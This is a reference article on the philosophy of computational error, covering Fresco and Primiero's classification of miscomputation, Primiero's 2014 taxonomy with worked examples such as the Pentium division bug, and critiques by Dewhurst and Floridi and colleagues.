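# Miscomputation: Nir Fresco and Giuseppe Primiero's classification of computational errors

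## What miscomputation is, and how the 2013 paper sorts it

A computing system miscomputes when it computes wrongly by some standard of correctness. A pocket calculator that shows 5 for 2 + 2 miscomputes. A calculator with a flat battery does not, because it computes nothing, and, as the later paper *How to Explain Miscomputation* puts it, to miscompute is still to compute. The philosophical question is what makes the result wrong. The calculator obeys the laws of physics whether it shows 4 or 5, so the standard must come from something other than those laws, and there is more than one possible source.

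In *Miscomputation* (2013), Nir Fresco and Giuseppe Primiero sort computational errors by the stage of design or execution at which they arise. Fresco is a professor at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, in its Epistemology & Cognition Lab. Primiero is a philosopher and logician at the University of Milan.

Fresco and Primiero complained that errors in computers had remained of interest only to computer science. That was slightly too strong, since the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini had listed several kinds of miscomputation in 2007, but philosophers had certainly written little on the subject. Philosophers of biology and of technology already had theories of malfunction, because any theory of what a thing is for must allow for things that fail to do it. A diseased heart, for example, still has the function of pumping blood. In *On malfunctioning software* (2014), Floridi, Fresco and Primiero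 call this a kind of litmus test for theories of function, and they quote two standard statements of the idea. Ruth Millikan holds that members of a functional category can always be defective, and Karen Neander holds that a biological part malfunctions when it cannot do what natural selection selected it for. Tools, such as a screwdriver with a worn tip, seem to fit the same pattern.

The theory of malfunction that fits hearts and screwdrivers doesn't carry over directly to computers, partly because a program passes through more people and more forms before it is used. Floridi and colleagues compare a screwdriver with a small program that calculates factorials. For the screwdriver, someone decides that it should turn screws, chooses rotation as the way to do it, and designs a tool with a tip that fits. For the program, someone must also devise an algorithm (multiply the number by the factorial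 of the number below it, and stop at 0) and write it in a programming language before any hardware can run it. Each of these steps can go wrong separately. A programmer might define the function for the wrong kind of number, or add where the algorithm should multiply, and the machine will then run the faulty program correctly.

### Specifications, levels and Turing's two errors

Engineers judge a system against its specification, the statement of what the system must do. A specification can look just like a description, but the two differ in what gets corrected when there is a mismatch. If a model of a bridge does not match the bridge, the modeller corrects the model, whereas if a program does not match its specification, the programmer corrects the program. The philosopher Raymond Turner therefore says that a specification has "correctness jurisdiction" over an artefact. The Stanford Encyclopedia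 of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, which Primiero co-wrote, adds Turner's caveat that this is an idealisation. Engineers do revise specifications, for instance when the thing specified turns out to be too expensive or physically impossible, or when the specification fails to express what the client wanted.

A level of abstraction is one layer at which someone can describe a computing system, from the designer's intention down to the running hardware. A programmer who writes "add 1 to the total" doesn't need to know where in memory the total is stored, but a lower layer has to determine that. The layers matter for error because each one sets the standard for the one below it. An algorithm is correct if it meets the specification, a program is correct if it implements the algorithm, and the hardware works correctly if it carries out the program's instructions. Several things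 at a lower level can meet the same standard. For example, a Python program and a Java program may use different methods to find a greatest common divisor and both be correct.

Fresco and Primiero started from a distinction Alan Turing drew in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* between errors of functioning and errors of conclusion. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's account, an error of functioning comes from a faulty physical implementation that cannot execute the program's instructions. An error of conclusion occurs when a machine that is in order, considered abstractly, still fails at the task people intended it for. This can happen when a program meets a specification that does not express what its users wanted. In *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*, Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025) distinguish failures in a program's physical execution from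 failures in its design. The 2013 classification mostly keeps Turing's first category intact and subdivides the second.

### Five levels and four kinds of error

Manganini (2025), in *Bias and Miscomputation*, a doctoral thesis that Primiero supervised, restates the five levels of the 2013 paper. The top level, functional specification, defines what the system should do as a mapping from inputs to outputs. The design specification level describes abstractly the particular functions and operations that will together achieve this, often in a formal language made for the purpose. At the algorithm design level, engineers turn this description into a step-by-step procedure. At the algorithm implementation level, programmers write the procedure in a language such as Python or Java, and software translates it into machine code. At the lowest level, algorithm execution, electric circuits and gates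 carry out the instructions.

The classification distributes four kinds of error over these levels. Mistakes are conceptual errors, which Manganini traces to misunderstandings between the people responsible for different levels. Failures are material errors: someone formulates the requirements wrongly, or puts them into practice badly. Slips are errors of syntax or semantics in the program text. Operational malfunctions are errors at run time that the hardware causes. (Primiero's 2014 paper uses "mistake", "failure" and "slip" again with other definitions; in this section they have their 2013 sense.)

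| Level | Mistake | Failure | Slip | Operational malfunction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Functional specification | yes | no | no | no |
| Design specification | yes | yes | no | no |
| Algorithm design | yes | yes | no | no |
| Algorithm implementation | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Algorithm execution | no | no | no | yes |

The difference between a mistake and a failure is easiest to see at the design specification level. A mistake there is an inconsistent design, whose requirements no system could satisfy together. A failure is an incomplete design, whose requirements are compatible but leave out something the system needs to do. This suggests why the top level, the functional specification, has no failures. A specification can be judged incomplete only against a fuller standard, and the five-level scheme has no higher level to provide one.

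The Stanford Encyclopedia uses a later list of levels, from a 2016 paper by Primiero, which puts the designer's intention on its own level above the specification. It also allows conceptual and material errors at any level, including the physical implementation, where a mistake would be an invalid hardware design, such as a wrong choice of logic gates. The bottom row of the table above includes only operational malfunctions. The later version seems better on this point, since people design chips as well as programs and can make the same sorts of error in both.

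### The conditions that each error breaks

Besides falling into four kinds, errors fall into three groups according to the type of condition they violate. Conceptual errors violate validity conditions, material errors violate correctness conditions, and performance errors violate physical conditions. (The Stanford Encyclopedia and Manganini both call performance errors "performable".) Conceptual errors produce mistakes, and material errors produce failures. Performance errors are the operational malfunctions, which Turing called errors of functioning. Slips can be conceptual or material. The Stanford Encyclopedia counts a breach of the language's grammar as a conceptual slip and a breach of its semantic rules, such as using a variable before giving it a value, as a material one.

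In their notes, Fresco and Primiero include both satisfiability and validity under "validity conditions". Both properties can be defined exactly for a specification in conjunctive normal form, which is a list of clauses that must all be true, where each clause says that at least one of several simple statements, or their negations, holds. The specification is satisfiable if at least one way of assigning truth and falsity to the simple statements makes every clause true. It is valid if every assignment does, which happens exactly when each clause contains some statement together with its own negation. In practice, satisfiability is the property that matters. An unsatisfiable specification is inconsistent, so no system can meet it, while a valid one would rule nothing out because any system would meet it. Satisfiability is hard to check, whereas checking validity in this form takes only a quick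 look at each clause.

Correctness conditions relate a program or algorithm to its specification. An algorithm is totally correct if it gives the output its specification requires and then halts. It is partially correct if its output is right, with no claim that it will halt. The notes to the 2013 paper add "logical correctness", which concerns whether a program's text obeys the construction rules of its language. This does not fit well with the encyclopedia's treatment of slips, which classifies a missing bracket as a conceptual error. If grammar is a matter of correctness, a missing bracket should be a material error.

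That disagreement matters little, because a program with a missing bracket will usually not compile. Buda and colleagues call slips the least interesting errors because modern development tools catch them before they can show up in a running system. One could even doubt whether a program that never runs can miscompute at all. The semantic slips are better examples of miscomputation, since a program that reads a variable too early may well run and give a wrong answer.

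### A traffic controller, level by level

Manganini uses a small specification that is convenient for seeing the whole scheme at work. A program controls the traffic lights where two roads, North and East, cross. Its designer wants vehicles to get through the junction as safely as possible, and writes, in temporal logic,

□ (North = Red ∨ East = Red)

The box means "always" and the ∨ means "or", so at every moment at least one of the two lights must be red. The formula is Manganini's, but the assignment of errors to it below is this reference's own illustration and isn't in her thesis or the 2013 paper.

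At the functional specification level, the city might ask for three things: one light is always red, every driver gets a green within ten seconds of arriving, and every green lasts at least twenty seconds. Each request is reasonable, but no system can meet all three. While North has its twenty seconds of green, East must stay red, so a driver who arrives at East just as North turns green waits too long. This is a mistake in the specification, and better work at the lower levels can't fix it.

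At the design specification level, a mistake might be a pair of conflicting priority rules, one sending North first when cars are waiting on both roads and the other sending East first. A failure might be a design that consists only of Manganini's formula. A controller that leaves both lights red forever satisfies the formula and is safe, but no car ever crosses. The formula is consistent but incomplete, because it omits the requirement that each road keep getting a green light. One could add □◇(North = Green) and □◇(East = Green), where the diamond means "at some later time", to rule out this controller.

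Verification would not have caught the problem, because it compares the system with the formula as written, and the permanently red controller satisfies that formula. This is true whether engineers run tests or have software inspect every state the system can reach, although the second method gives a much stronger guarantee.

Calling this a failure is complicated because Manganini treats the formula as the functional specification itself, standing for the designer's intention, and the 2013 table has no failures at that level. The example fits the table only if the formula is separate from the intended function (getting traffic across safely) and belongs to the design meant to deliver it. Otherwise the formula is incomplete only compared with what the designer had in mind, and classifying the error requires the separate level for intentions that Primiero added later.

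If the design is complete, errors can still occur at later levels. At the algorithm design level, an engineer might write a procedure that turns East green at the instant North goes from green to amber. For a few seconds neither light is red, so the algorithm does not meet the specification, which is a failure. At the algorithm implementation level, the programmer may leave out a bracket (a syntactic slip) or read the state of the East light before anything has set it (a semantic slip). The programmer may also leave out the algorithm's pause during which both lights are red. The code is then well formed but does the wrong thing, which is also a failure.

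A programmer might include the pause but read "3 seconds" as "3 milliseconds". This looks like a mistake by Manganini's definition, since it comes from a misunderstanding between the people responsible for two levels. By the encyclopedia's definition it looks like a failure, because the program is consistent but does not match the standard above it. The two definitions can classify the same error differently because Manganini's goes by the cause of the error and the encyclopedia's by the condition it breaks. The boundary between mistakes and failures is therefore less firm than it looks in the table, although the millisecond pause is a design error under either definition.

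Finally, an operational malfunction occurs at the execution level, as when a relay sticks and holds North on green after the program has commanded red. Such a malfunction need not violate the specification. Manganini describes a minor hardware fault that keeps one light red for a few seconds longer than the designer intended. Both lights may be red during those seconds, but her formula is still true.

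The bad algorithm, the missing pause and the stuck relay can all look the same to a driver who sees two green lights. To tell them apart, an engineer has to compare neighbouring levels until two of them do not match.

### The Pentium bug: a design error in silicon

Hardware errors can be design errors as well as operational malfunctions. The division bug in Intel's Pentium processor was a design error, and Fresco and Primiero list Intel's analysis of it among their references.

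Intel released the Pentium in 1993. In October 1994, a mathematics professor named Nicely, who was summing reciprocals of prime numbers, found that his machine got 1/824633702441 wrong. Multiplying a number by its reciprocal should give 1, but the Pentium gave 0.999999996274709702, according to his message of that month, which the software company PVS-Studio reproduces. The quotient was too small by almost four parts in a billion. He found the same bug in every Pentium he tested but in none of the older models he tried.

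The cause lay in the Pentium's method of division, which produces a quotient one base-4 digit at a time and looks up each digit (−2, −1, 0, 1 or 2) in a table. If *d* is the divisor, *p* the remainder so far and *q* the chosen digit, the next remainder is 4(*p* − *qd*). The method works as long as the remainder never exceeds 8/3 of *d* in size. Edelman (1997) explains the rare failures in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*. Five entries in the table held 0 instead of 2. When the remainder is just under 8/3 of *d*, the digit 2 keeps the next remainder within the limit. The digit 0 subtracts nothing, so the next remainder is about ten times *d*, and later digits cannot correct the error.

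How did the zeros get there? Intel said in 1994 that a script had dropped the entries while loading the table into the chip's circuitry. Ken Shirriff, in *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), gives a different explanation. He read the pattern of transistors off the chip under a microscope, reconstructed the table, and found 16 missing entries, of which 11 happen to be harmless. They lie along a line that corresponds to a wrong mathematical bound for the region where the digit must be 2. A copying accident would hardly leave such a pattern, so his account is the more convincing. (He suspects that Intel's "script" was the program that generated the table, with the mathematical error inside it.)

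The error is classified in nearly the same way on both accounts. It is a failure in designing the algorithm if Shirriff is right, and in implementing it if Intel is right. Either way, the transistors worked as they were laid out, and the same two numbers give the same wrong answer every time. Replacing one Pentium with another of the same design would not have fixed the error, whereas replacing a stuck relay fixes the traffic light. Intel had to change the table, and did so by filling all the unused entries with 2. The recall cost it $475 million.

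The chip's fault counts as a design error because it traces back to people. Floridi and colleagues, restating the 2013 view, attribute design errors only to an external agent, the producer of the system, which in this case was Intel. From a spreadsheet user's point of view, though, the chip failed to carry out a correct program, which sounds like Turing's error of functioning.

Some early Intel 386 processors are harder to place in the table. Shirriff also mentions these chips, which unpredictably got 32-bit multiplications wrong at particular temperatures, voltages and clock frequencies. The symptoms look like an operational malfunction, a breach of physical conditions at run time, but the cause was a design error, a layout that left too little electrical margin. The symptoms and the cause belong in different columns, and the table has no rule for choosing between them.

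The answer is clear enough for the Pentium, and it supports the main conclusion of the 2013 paper, that "malfunction", as philosophers of artefacts typically use the word, covers only one type of miscomputation. The worn screwdriver and the diseased heart correspond to the stuck relay, a particular thing that can no longer do what things of its kind are for. The flawed Pentium and the controller that keeps both lights red were never in that condition. Some critics reply that cases like these should not count as miscomputation, but Fresco and Primiero do count them, and these cases take up most of the table.

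## The 2014 taxonomy: errors in any system that processes information

The 2013 classification covers computing systems and the people who design them. In *A Taxonomy of Errors for Information Systems* (2014), Primiero proposed a wider one for anything that gets from one piece of information to another by following rules. This includes a person writing a proof, a scientist testing a theory and a program processing data. He kept the words "mistake", "failure" and "slip" but redefined all three. This section uses the 2014 definitions except where it mentions 2013.

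Popper and later philosophers of science, including Kuhn and Lakatos, wrote at length about how scientists come to give up hypotheses. Primiero complains that none of them tried to sort errors by source or type. He also thinks that people now reason so much with the help of computers that human and mechanical reasoning probably have similar methods, including methods for handling error. He supports this with the Curry–Howard correspondence, which formally matches a proposition with a specification, and a proof of the proposition with a program that meets the specification. For instance, a proof of "if A then B" is a program that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.

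If proofs and programs are the same kind of object, a classification of errors in one should also apply to the other. However, the correspondence is exact only for formal proofs and for programs in suitable languages, and Primiero calls the step to human reasoning an analogy. In a footnote, he also excludes a good deal of human error, namely errors caused by lapses of attention or memory, although some of his examples involve inattention.

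### Goals, procedures and three basic errors

An information system, in Primiero's sense, moves through a series of states. Some content holds at each state, and the system uses it to get access to the content of the next one. The goal is the state at which the intended content, A, is valid. For a program, this means that the specification is met. A strategy is the collection of rules that the system uses to get from its initial state to the goal. A procedure is a strategy together with the states it passes through, by which the system correctly reaches the goal. (Taken strictly, this rules out bad procedures altogether, so in the definitions of error below "procedure" has to mean an attempted one.)

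Primiero defines three basic errors. The examples here, which are not his, all involve someone who wants to establish that a number is prime.

- An inappropriate procedure is one carried out to reach a goal that requires a different procedure. Checking that 97 is odd is inappropriate, however carefully one does it, because many odd numbers are not prime.
- An invalid procedure is one used to establish A when a valid procedure would establish not-A. Someone who divides 91 by 2, 3 and 5, finds a remainder each time and declares 91 prime has used an invalid procedure, since dividing by 7 as well would have shown that it isn't.
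- An appropriate procedure can also be badly executed. Dividing 97 by 2, 3, 5 and 7 is the right method, but one might get a remainder wrong along the way. The conclusion can still be true, and Primiero compares this case to a true claim with a faulty justification.

A correct procedure for not-A is not an error. Someone who hoped that 91 was prime learns something by finding that 7 divides it, just as a scientist does by refuting a hypothesis.

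The errors also differ in how certain they leave the system about its goal. A system with no procedure for its goal is completely uncertain about it, and one that executes its procedure badly is partly uncertain. A system that pairs the goal with the wrong procedure has false certainty, which seems the most harmful result because nothing prompts anyone to look again. Primiero's main example is applying old methods to a problem that needs new concepts. Repeating the procedure more carefully usually helps with bad execution, but it will not help in this case.

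The taxonomy is qualitative. Primiero sets aside statistical error, including false positives and false negatives, and uses "uncertainty" to mean incomplete or inaccessible data, not probability. His scheme therefore has no category for a method that works as intended but is still wrong in two cases out of a hundred, which is a serious gap for trained models.

### Three families in two categories

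The main taxonomy divides errors into mistakes, failures and slips. A mistake occurs when someone describes the problem or specification badly, or designs the wrong plan for it. A failure concerns the rules the system uses to solve the problem, or the resources those rules need. A slip occurs when the system applies rules that suit the goal but does not meet some formal criterion, such as efficiency. Each type has a conceptual and a material form, so there are six categories.

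| Family | Conceptual | Material |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistake | Ill-defined problem: division by 3 must leave no remainder, but the permitted inputs include numbers that are not multiples of 3 | Badly designed solution: a test for multiples of three coded as `x % 2 === 0` |
| Failure | Wrong rule: applying to "A or B" a rule that is valid only for "A and B" | Unreachable resource: an undeclared variable, or a database that the user has no permission to read |
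| Slip | Inefficient design: running a test for even numbers on all the natural numbers when a simple function could have supplied suitable inputs | Poor performance: proving every theorem by contradiction when induction would sometimes be more elegant |

The wrong rule in the table is conjunction elimination, which allows one to infer A from "A and B". Applied to "A or B" it is invalid, since B might be the only true part. Primiero also counts the misformulation of a good rule as a conceptual failure, and his example is inferring "(A and B) or C" from "A and B" by conjunction introduction. This is a slightly odd choice, because the inference is valid. It just isn't conjunction introduction, which would need C as a further premise and would give "(A and B) and C". (Buda and colleagues later used these two headings to classify a computer virus and art made in a spreadsheet.)

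Other failures are closer to everyday reasoning. The taxonomy classes confirmation bias as a conceptual failure, since it is a way of ignoring relevant context. Material failures include looking for a resource in the wrong place and skipping a branch that should have been checked.

The example of a conceptual slip contains a separate error. Primiero suggests using the function n × 2 − 1 to supply inputs to the test for even numbers, but it produces only odd numbers. He presumably meant n × 2.

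The three basic errors do not correspond one to one with the three families. Failures, for example, appear under all three definitions. Primiero also puts conceptual failures under invalid procedures in one passage and under inappropriate procedures in another. The grid is clearer than the definitions, and later writers have mostly used the grid.

### Changes from 2013 and from engineers' usage

By the 2013 definitions, a "conceptual failure" would be a contradiction in terms. In 2014 it is one of the six cells.

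The meaning of "slip" changed most. It used to mean a flaw in the program text, but in 2014 it mainly means inefficiency or inelegance, and a system with a slip can still reach a valid result. The old examples now fall under other categories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists using a variable before it has a value as a material slip, but in 2014 Primiero counts a similar error, the undeclared variable, as a material failure.

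The new slips may not be miscomputations. A proof by contradiction that could have been a proof by induction is still a proof, and a slow program that gives the right answer has computed correctly unless its specification sets a time limit. If the program exceeds such a limit, it violates its specification, and the error looks more like a failure than a slip.

The operational malfunction has no counterpart in the new grid. A stuck relay fits the definition of an appropriate procedure badly executed, but hardware does not appear in any of the six cells.

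Software engineers use some of these words differently. As Primiero describes their usage, an error is a bad decision during development, a defect is a mismatch between the expected and actual results of a test, and a failure is unacceptable behaviour of the system, typically a crash. Suppose a designer leaves a procedure undefined, and the program enters an infinite loop, uses up all the memory and crashes. Engineers would call the crash the failure, while Primiero uses the word for the faulty procedure that caused it. He finds their usage slightly confusing because it names an event rather than its cause. But engineers have a good reason for it, since people usually see a crash before they know what caused it and need a word for it in the meantime.

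### Is `x % 2 === 0` a mistake or a slip?

The expression `x % 2 === 0` tests whether x is even by checking that dividing it by 2 leaves no remainder. As a test for multiples of three, it is right for exactly half of the whole numbers, including 6 (a multiple of both 2 and 3) and 5 (a multiple of neither), and wrong for the rest, including 4 and 9. The syntax is correct and the code runs, so the error shows up only when someone compares the output with the specification. Primiero calls it a material mistake because he thinks it occurred at the design level, when someone turned the requirements into an algorithm.

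The code alone cannot establish whether the programmer's plan or its execution was wrong. The programmer may have misread the requirement as "multiples of two" and written code that correctly implements the wrong plan. Or they may have planned the right test and pressed the wrong key, which most people would call a slip.

Deciding between the two requires knowing what the programmer intended before typing the line. Primiero's name for the function, `isMultipleOfThree`, is some evidence for a typing error. A design note or the programmer's own tests would also help. For example, a test that passes only if the function accepts 4 would suggest a misreading. Another check is to show the programmer the line and see whether they spot the error at once. The distinction affects the repair, because correcting a typing error takes one new character, but someone who misread the requirement may have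 made the same error throughout the program.

Even if it was a typing error, it isn't clearly a slip under the 2014 definitions, because a slip applies a rule that suits the goal and the rule in the finished code doesn't. Inaccurate encoding "by inattention", which Primiero lists as a material failure, fits better, but his footnote excludes errors caused by lapses of attention. When he relates his taxonomy to software engineering, however, he classifies all breaches of correctness at the implementation stage as failures, which would cover this line whatever the programmer was thinking. It would also be a failure under the Stanford Encyclopedia's version of the 2013 scheme.

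An error's family in the 2014 taxonomy thus depends partly on the error's history and partly on the condition it breaks. The traffic controller's millisecond pause raised the same difficulty, and the wider taxonomy makes it worse because "mistake" now covers both conceptual and material bad plans.

### Errors that cause other errors

Primiero adds that one error can trigger another. Suppose the designer of a division function makes the mistake of not specifying what happens when the divisor is zero. When a user later asks for 5 divided by 0, the program looks for a value that does not exist, which is a failure. A failure can also lead to a mistake. Someone constructing a proof may pick a wrong rule (a failure), which leads to a wrong subgoal and then to a wrong plan for the rest of the proof (a mistake).

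The idea of a chain helps with cases like the early Intel 386 chips, whose symptoms and cause belonged in different columns of the 2013 table. An engineer can classify each link separately instead of choosing one label for the whole episode, and can also use the chain to see where to make the repair. Correcting the design of the function deals with every request to divide by zero, rather than just the one caught at run time.

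Primiero's last example is less convincing. A website requires a strong password, and a user typing carelessly enters six letters with no digits or symbols. The program correctly rejects the password, so there is no failure. But the user and the machine together have not reached the goal of setting a valid password, and Primiero concludes that the slip has caused a mistake. Yet nobody described the problem wrongly or designed a bad solution to it. The program did what its designer wanted, so by the 2013 standard nothing has miscomputed. Primiero finds an error only because his information system now includes the user.

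### What the Coq definitions establish

Primiero also wrote his taxonomy in the language of Coq (now called Rocq), a proof assistant, which is a program that checks whether users' definitions and proofs obey the rules of its logic. For each family he gives a list of possible errors, "check" definitions meant to find the source of an error, and "resolve" definitions meant to replace the faulty part. For a wrong rule, for instance, the check should look for a rule that gives a valid result. Primiero describes the result as an error-testing method that Coq has verified as correct.

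The definitions of failure do not support this. (The following argument is this reference's own observation.) In each of the four cases, the code matches the proposition A against a single name and returns a negation, which Coq writes with `~`.

| Case of failure | Name that A is matched against | Result as written | What it amounts to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong rule | `match_rule` | `~A` | not A |
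| Right rule, badly applied | `context_rule` | `~A` | not A |
| Wrong address | `B` | `~B` | not A |
| Unreachable resource | `t` | `~t` | not A |

This is because Coq treats a name in this position as a variable unless it is a constructor (one of the basic forms that values of a data type can take), as Cornes and Herbelin explain in *Extended pattern-matching*, a chapter of the Coq manual. A variable matches anything, so matching A against `B` only gives A a second name, and `~B` means "not A". The name `match_rule` also matches A and is then never used. The four cases of failure differ only in name, and nothing in them represents a rule, an address or a resource. The paper's printed output includes Coq's warning that it was reading `B` as a variable. The current Rocq Prover manual describes a variable that goes unused after a match, as `match_rule` does, as a sign of a potential error.

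The definitions for checking and resolving failures have the same problem. An algorithm in Coq would normally be a function that computes an output from an input, but Primiero's "check" definitions only declare new types of object. The check for an unreachable resource in effect allows a certain label to be attached to A, given a proof of "not A", but does not search for the resource. The resolve definition for a wrong rule pairs A with "if not A, then not not A", which is logically equivalent to "not not A" and contains no corrected rule.

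Coq accepted all these definitions. Before accepting such a definition, it checks that each constructor produces something of the type being defined, and that the type refers to itself only in ways that keep the logic sound, a requirement known in the Rocq Prover manual as the positivity condition. Passing these checks shows that the definitions are well formed, but not that they can detect or repair an error. To show that, Primiero would have needed a function that takes a procedure and a goal and returns a diagnosis, along with a proof that the diagnosis is always right. The code therefore adds no support for the taxonomy, though the taxonomy doesn't depend on it. In his conclusion, Primiero leaves a proper formal language for handling errors to future work.

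### Comparison with observed software errors

Horner and Symons (2019), in *Understanding Error Rates in Software Engineering*, compared Primiero's taxonomy with one drawn from bugs that engineers had found. They went through the abstracts in a leading software engineering journal that mentioned software errors, about a hundred papers since 1970, and kept the eleven that gave error rates for at least five projects and covered a broad range of errors and applications. Together, these papers listed more than a hundred types of error, with almost no overlap in wording, but Horner and Symons found that four older categories could cover them all: misunderstanding the specification, faulty logic, numerical errors and errors in managing memory.

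The error rates ranged from 0.5 to 3 per hundred lines of code. Horner and Symons put the typical rate at one or two, and found that it had hardly changed in forty years despite industry-wide efforts to lower it. Horner also ran an automatic code analyser on Linux, excluding its kernel, and found 2 errors per hundred lines.

These figures are rough. Only three of the twelve rates in their summary come with a standard deviation, and one is an order-of-magnitude estimate. The Linux figure may be too high, since analysers of this type flag suspicious code that can be harmless. The data also leave out many mistakes. Horner and Symons cite an estimate that about 15% of software projects end before or shortly after completion because the specification did not state what the client needed, and the data include none of these projects.

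Horner and Symons found that the categories of the two taxonomies overlapped but did not match one to one. All memory errors counted as material failures, while misunderstandings of the specification could be conceptual mistakes or conceptual failures. Slips had no clear counterpart in the observed errors. Horner and Symons take this as a sign that the empirical categories are too coarse and could miss important features of error. A simpler explanation for the lack of slips is that people rarely report a bug when a program reaches the right result inelegantly.

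Horner and Symons also found slips the least clearly defined of the three families. Primiero defines slips as material errors and then divides them into conceptual and material ones, so Horner and Symons delete the word "material" from his definition. Their own example of a conceptual slip is using a second-order method of numerical integration where the problem requires a more accurate fourth-order one. But choosing a method that doesn't suit its goal seems closer to one of Primiero's conceptual failures, the choice of a rule with "insufficient computational depth". If sympathetic readers place an example in a different family from the one his definitions suggest, programmers who use the taxonomy to log bugs will probably disagree about where errors belong too. Horner and Symons acknowledge that no taxonomy is likely to divide software errors cleanly, and that a typographical error could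 belong to almost any type.

Fresco and Primiero expected the finer taxonomy to be more useful for reducing errors, because it separates more cases and rests on an explicit model of computation, but they did not claim to have shown this. Measured error rates indicate how common errors are but may be of little help in preventing them, and in their view only an experiment could show whether one taxonomy reduces errors better than another. They sketched such an experiment for a software engineering class but did not run it. Two teams would write the same software. One team would log every misunderstanding of the specification under a single heading, and the other would use several, such as ambiguous wording, failure to see what a clear specification implies, and choice of an unsuitable algorithm. The instructors would compare the teams' error rates and repeat the exercise until they had enough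 data.

The second team's headings are not Primiero's six cells, so the experiment would test whether finer categories help in general, not whether his do. An easier first step would be to give several programmers the same list of bugs and see how often they put each bug in the same cell.

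## Whether design errors count and whether software can malfunction

In 2014 the philosopher Joe Dewhurst replied to Fresco and Primiero that the design errors in their table are not miscomputations at all. He argued from the mechanistic account of computation, the view, due chiefly to Gualtiero Piccinini, that computing is what certain physical mechanisms have the function of doing. On this account, a computer's parts take in digits, which in an electronic machine are ranges of voltage, and turn them into other digits according to a rule. Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, restates the argument, which comes to this:

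1. A computing mechanism transforms digits by the rules it has, and it understands neither the rules nor anything the digits stand for.
2. The right standard for it is therefore its actual design, including the program it is running, and not what the designer or programmer intended.
3. A mechanism in good physical order meets this standard whatever program it runs.
4. So a programmer's error does not make the mechanism miscompute.

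On this view, the traffic controller that keeps both lights red is computing correctly, and the error is entirely its designer's. Dewhurst treats manufacturing errors the same way. A badly made chip either doesn't compute or correctly computes whatever function its actual circuits implement. By this reasoning, the flawed Pentium correctly computed a function slightly different from division.

It is doubtful that the choice of standard follows from the machine's lack of understanding. A thermometer doesn't understand temperature, but it is still wrong when it shows 30 degrees in a room at 20, even if the only cause is a badly printed scale. Dewhurst's view of who made the error is more plausible, but Fresco and Primiero mostly agree with him about that. He quotes them as arguing that a computational system itself can only make an error of functioning. Their disagreement is over the word "miscomputation",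 which Dewhurst wanted to keep for faults of the machine.

### Dewhurst's argument about hardware faults

The 2014 argument still counted operational malfunctions as miscomputations, but in 2020 Dewhurst stopped counting these too. One of his examples is an AND gate, a component that gives a high output voltage only when both of its inputs are high. Suppose the gate becomes so sensitive that one high input is enough, which is how an OR gate behaves. Most people would say that it is still an AND gate but now gives wrong answers.

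Dewhurst replies that a component's physical structure determines how it responds to inputs, and that response determines which rule it follows. The gate's structure has changed, so it now follows a different rule and computes OR correctly. He accepts that the gate has malfunctioned but denies that it miscomputes. Other faults, such as a machine catching fire, stop the system from computing anything, as a flat battery does. Every hardware fault therefore either ends the computation or replaces it with a different one. Since design errors aren't miscomputations either, he concludes that there are only hardware problems and programming errors, with no separate category of miscomputation.

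This argument sets too low a standard for correctness. If the rule is whatever the structure makes the gate do, no output could break it, and "computes correctly" means no more than "computes". Brief faults are also awkward for Dewhurst. When a stray particle flips one bit in memory and the machine then carries on normally, he would have to say that the machine followed a new rule for an instant and went back to the old one. He could accept this and add that any further standard comes from the people who design and use the machine. But Fresco and Primiero can say the same, because people write the specifications that their classification uses.

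Dewhurst allows one possible exception under semantic accounts of computation, which hold that a system computes only if its states represent something. On these accounts, a hardware fault might make a state misrepresent the world and lead to a wrong output, which could count as a miscomputation. But he doesn't think semantic accounts work.

If Dewhurst is right, Fresco and Primiero can keep their table of errors but not miscomputation as a general category. He credits their taxonomy with showing how little the different errors have in common, and notes that a programming error, a manufacturing defect and an operational malfunction each need their own diagnosis and repair. He doesn't object to using the word "miscomputation" informally. Losing the general category would matter more to Piccinini, who lists explaining miscomputation as one of six requirements for any theory of physical computation.

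Chris Tucker, in *How to Explain Miscomputation*, explains cases like the altered gate by distinguishing two functions. The gate's actual function is what it now computes, which depends only on its own structure. Its proper function is what it is supposed to compute, which can depend on its history or its designer's intentions. The gate miscomputes because its actual function is OR and its proper function is AND. As Dewhurst reads Tucker, design errors can produce the same mismatch. Dewhurst accepts that such mismatches explain what people usually call miscomputation, but he would use the term "computation" only for actual functions, so the remaining disagreement is largely verbal.

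### Why a copy of a program cannot malfunction

Floridi and colleagues asked a narrower question, whether software can malfunction the way a screwdriver can. They separate dysfunction, in which an artefact does not do what it is supposed to, from misfunction, in which it can do that but also has unwanted side effects. They also separate types from tokens. A type is a general design, and a token is one item made to that design. For software, the type is the compiled program and a token is one installed copy.

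Their definitions depend on comparisons. A token dysfunctions if it is less reliable or effective than one can justifiably expect of its type, so a cheap dart gun that often misses does not dysfunction as long as other guns of the same type miss as often. A token misfunctions if it has a side effect that normal tokens of its type do not have and that gives people a reason not to use it. A type misfunctions if its tokens typically have a side effect that gives people a reason not to use them and a comparable type could do the same job without that side effect.

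The last condition is included because many artefacts have bad effects even when they work well. Floridi and colleagues do not count a petrol car's pollution as a misfunction, since burning petrol always pollutes, though they think this judgement may change as clean cars become available at a similar cost.

| | Ordinary artefacts | Software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dysfunction of a token | A starter motor with missing teeth sometimes fails to start the car | Impossible |
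| Misfunction of a token | A water heater leaks carbon monoxide because a seal has failed | Impossible |
| Dysfunction of a type | Usually just bad design, as with a model of pen that barely writes | Impossible |
| Misfunction of a type | A model of oven scorches the floor because it has no heat shield | Possible, but only by comparison with another type |

According to the argument against dysfunction, a copy of a program can dysfunction only by performing worse than other copies of the same program. But all the copies contain the same instructions, so they perform alike on hardware that works, and none can dysfunction. Floridi and colleagues imagine a programmer who means to write a program that calculates x × y but writes one that calculates x + y. Every copy adds, so they hold that addition is the right standard for a copy, and that each copy meets it perfectly. Dewhurst's 2014 argument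 is very similar, and he cites their view that such faults are "simply design errors" to support it.

A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, so a faulty one can make a correct program fail on sound hardware. Floridi and colleagues attribute the fault to the compiler. The compiler is also software, so the same argument applies to its copies, and it is not an exception.

Floridi and colleagues argue that copies cannot misfunction either, because there are no normal copies to compare them with. Their example is a faulty update to the online game *EVE Online* that stopped players' computers from starting. Every copy of the update contained the error, so it was an error in the design.

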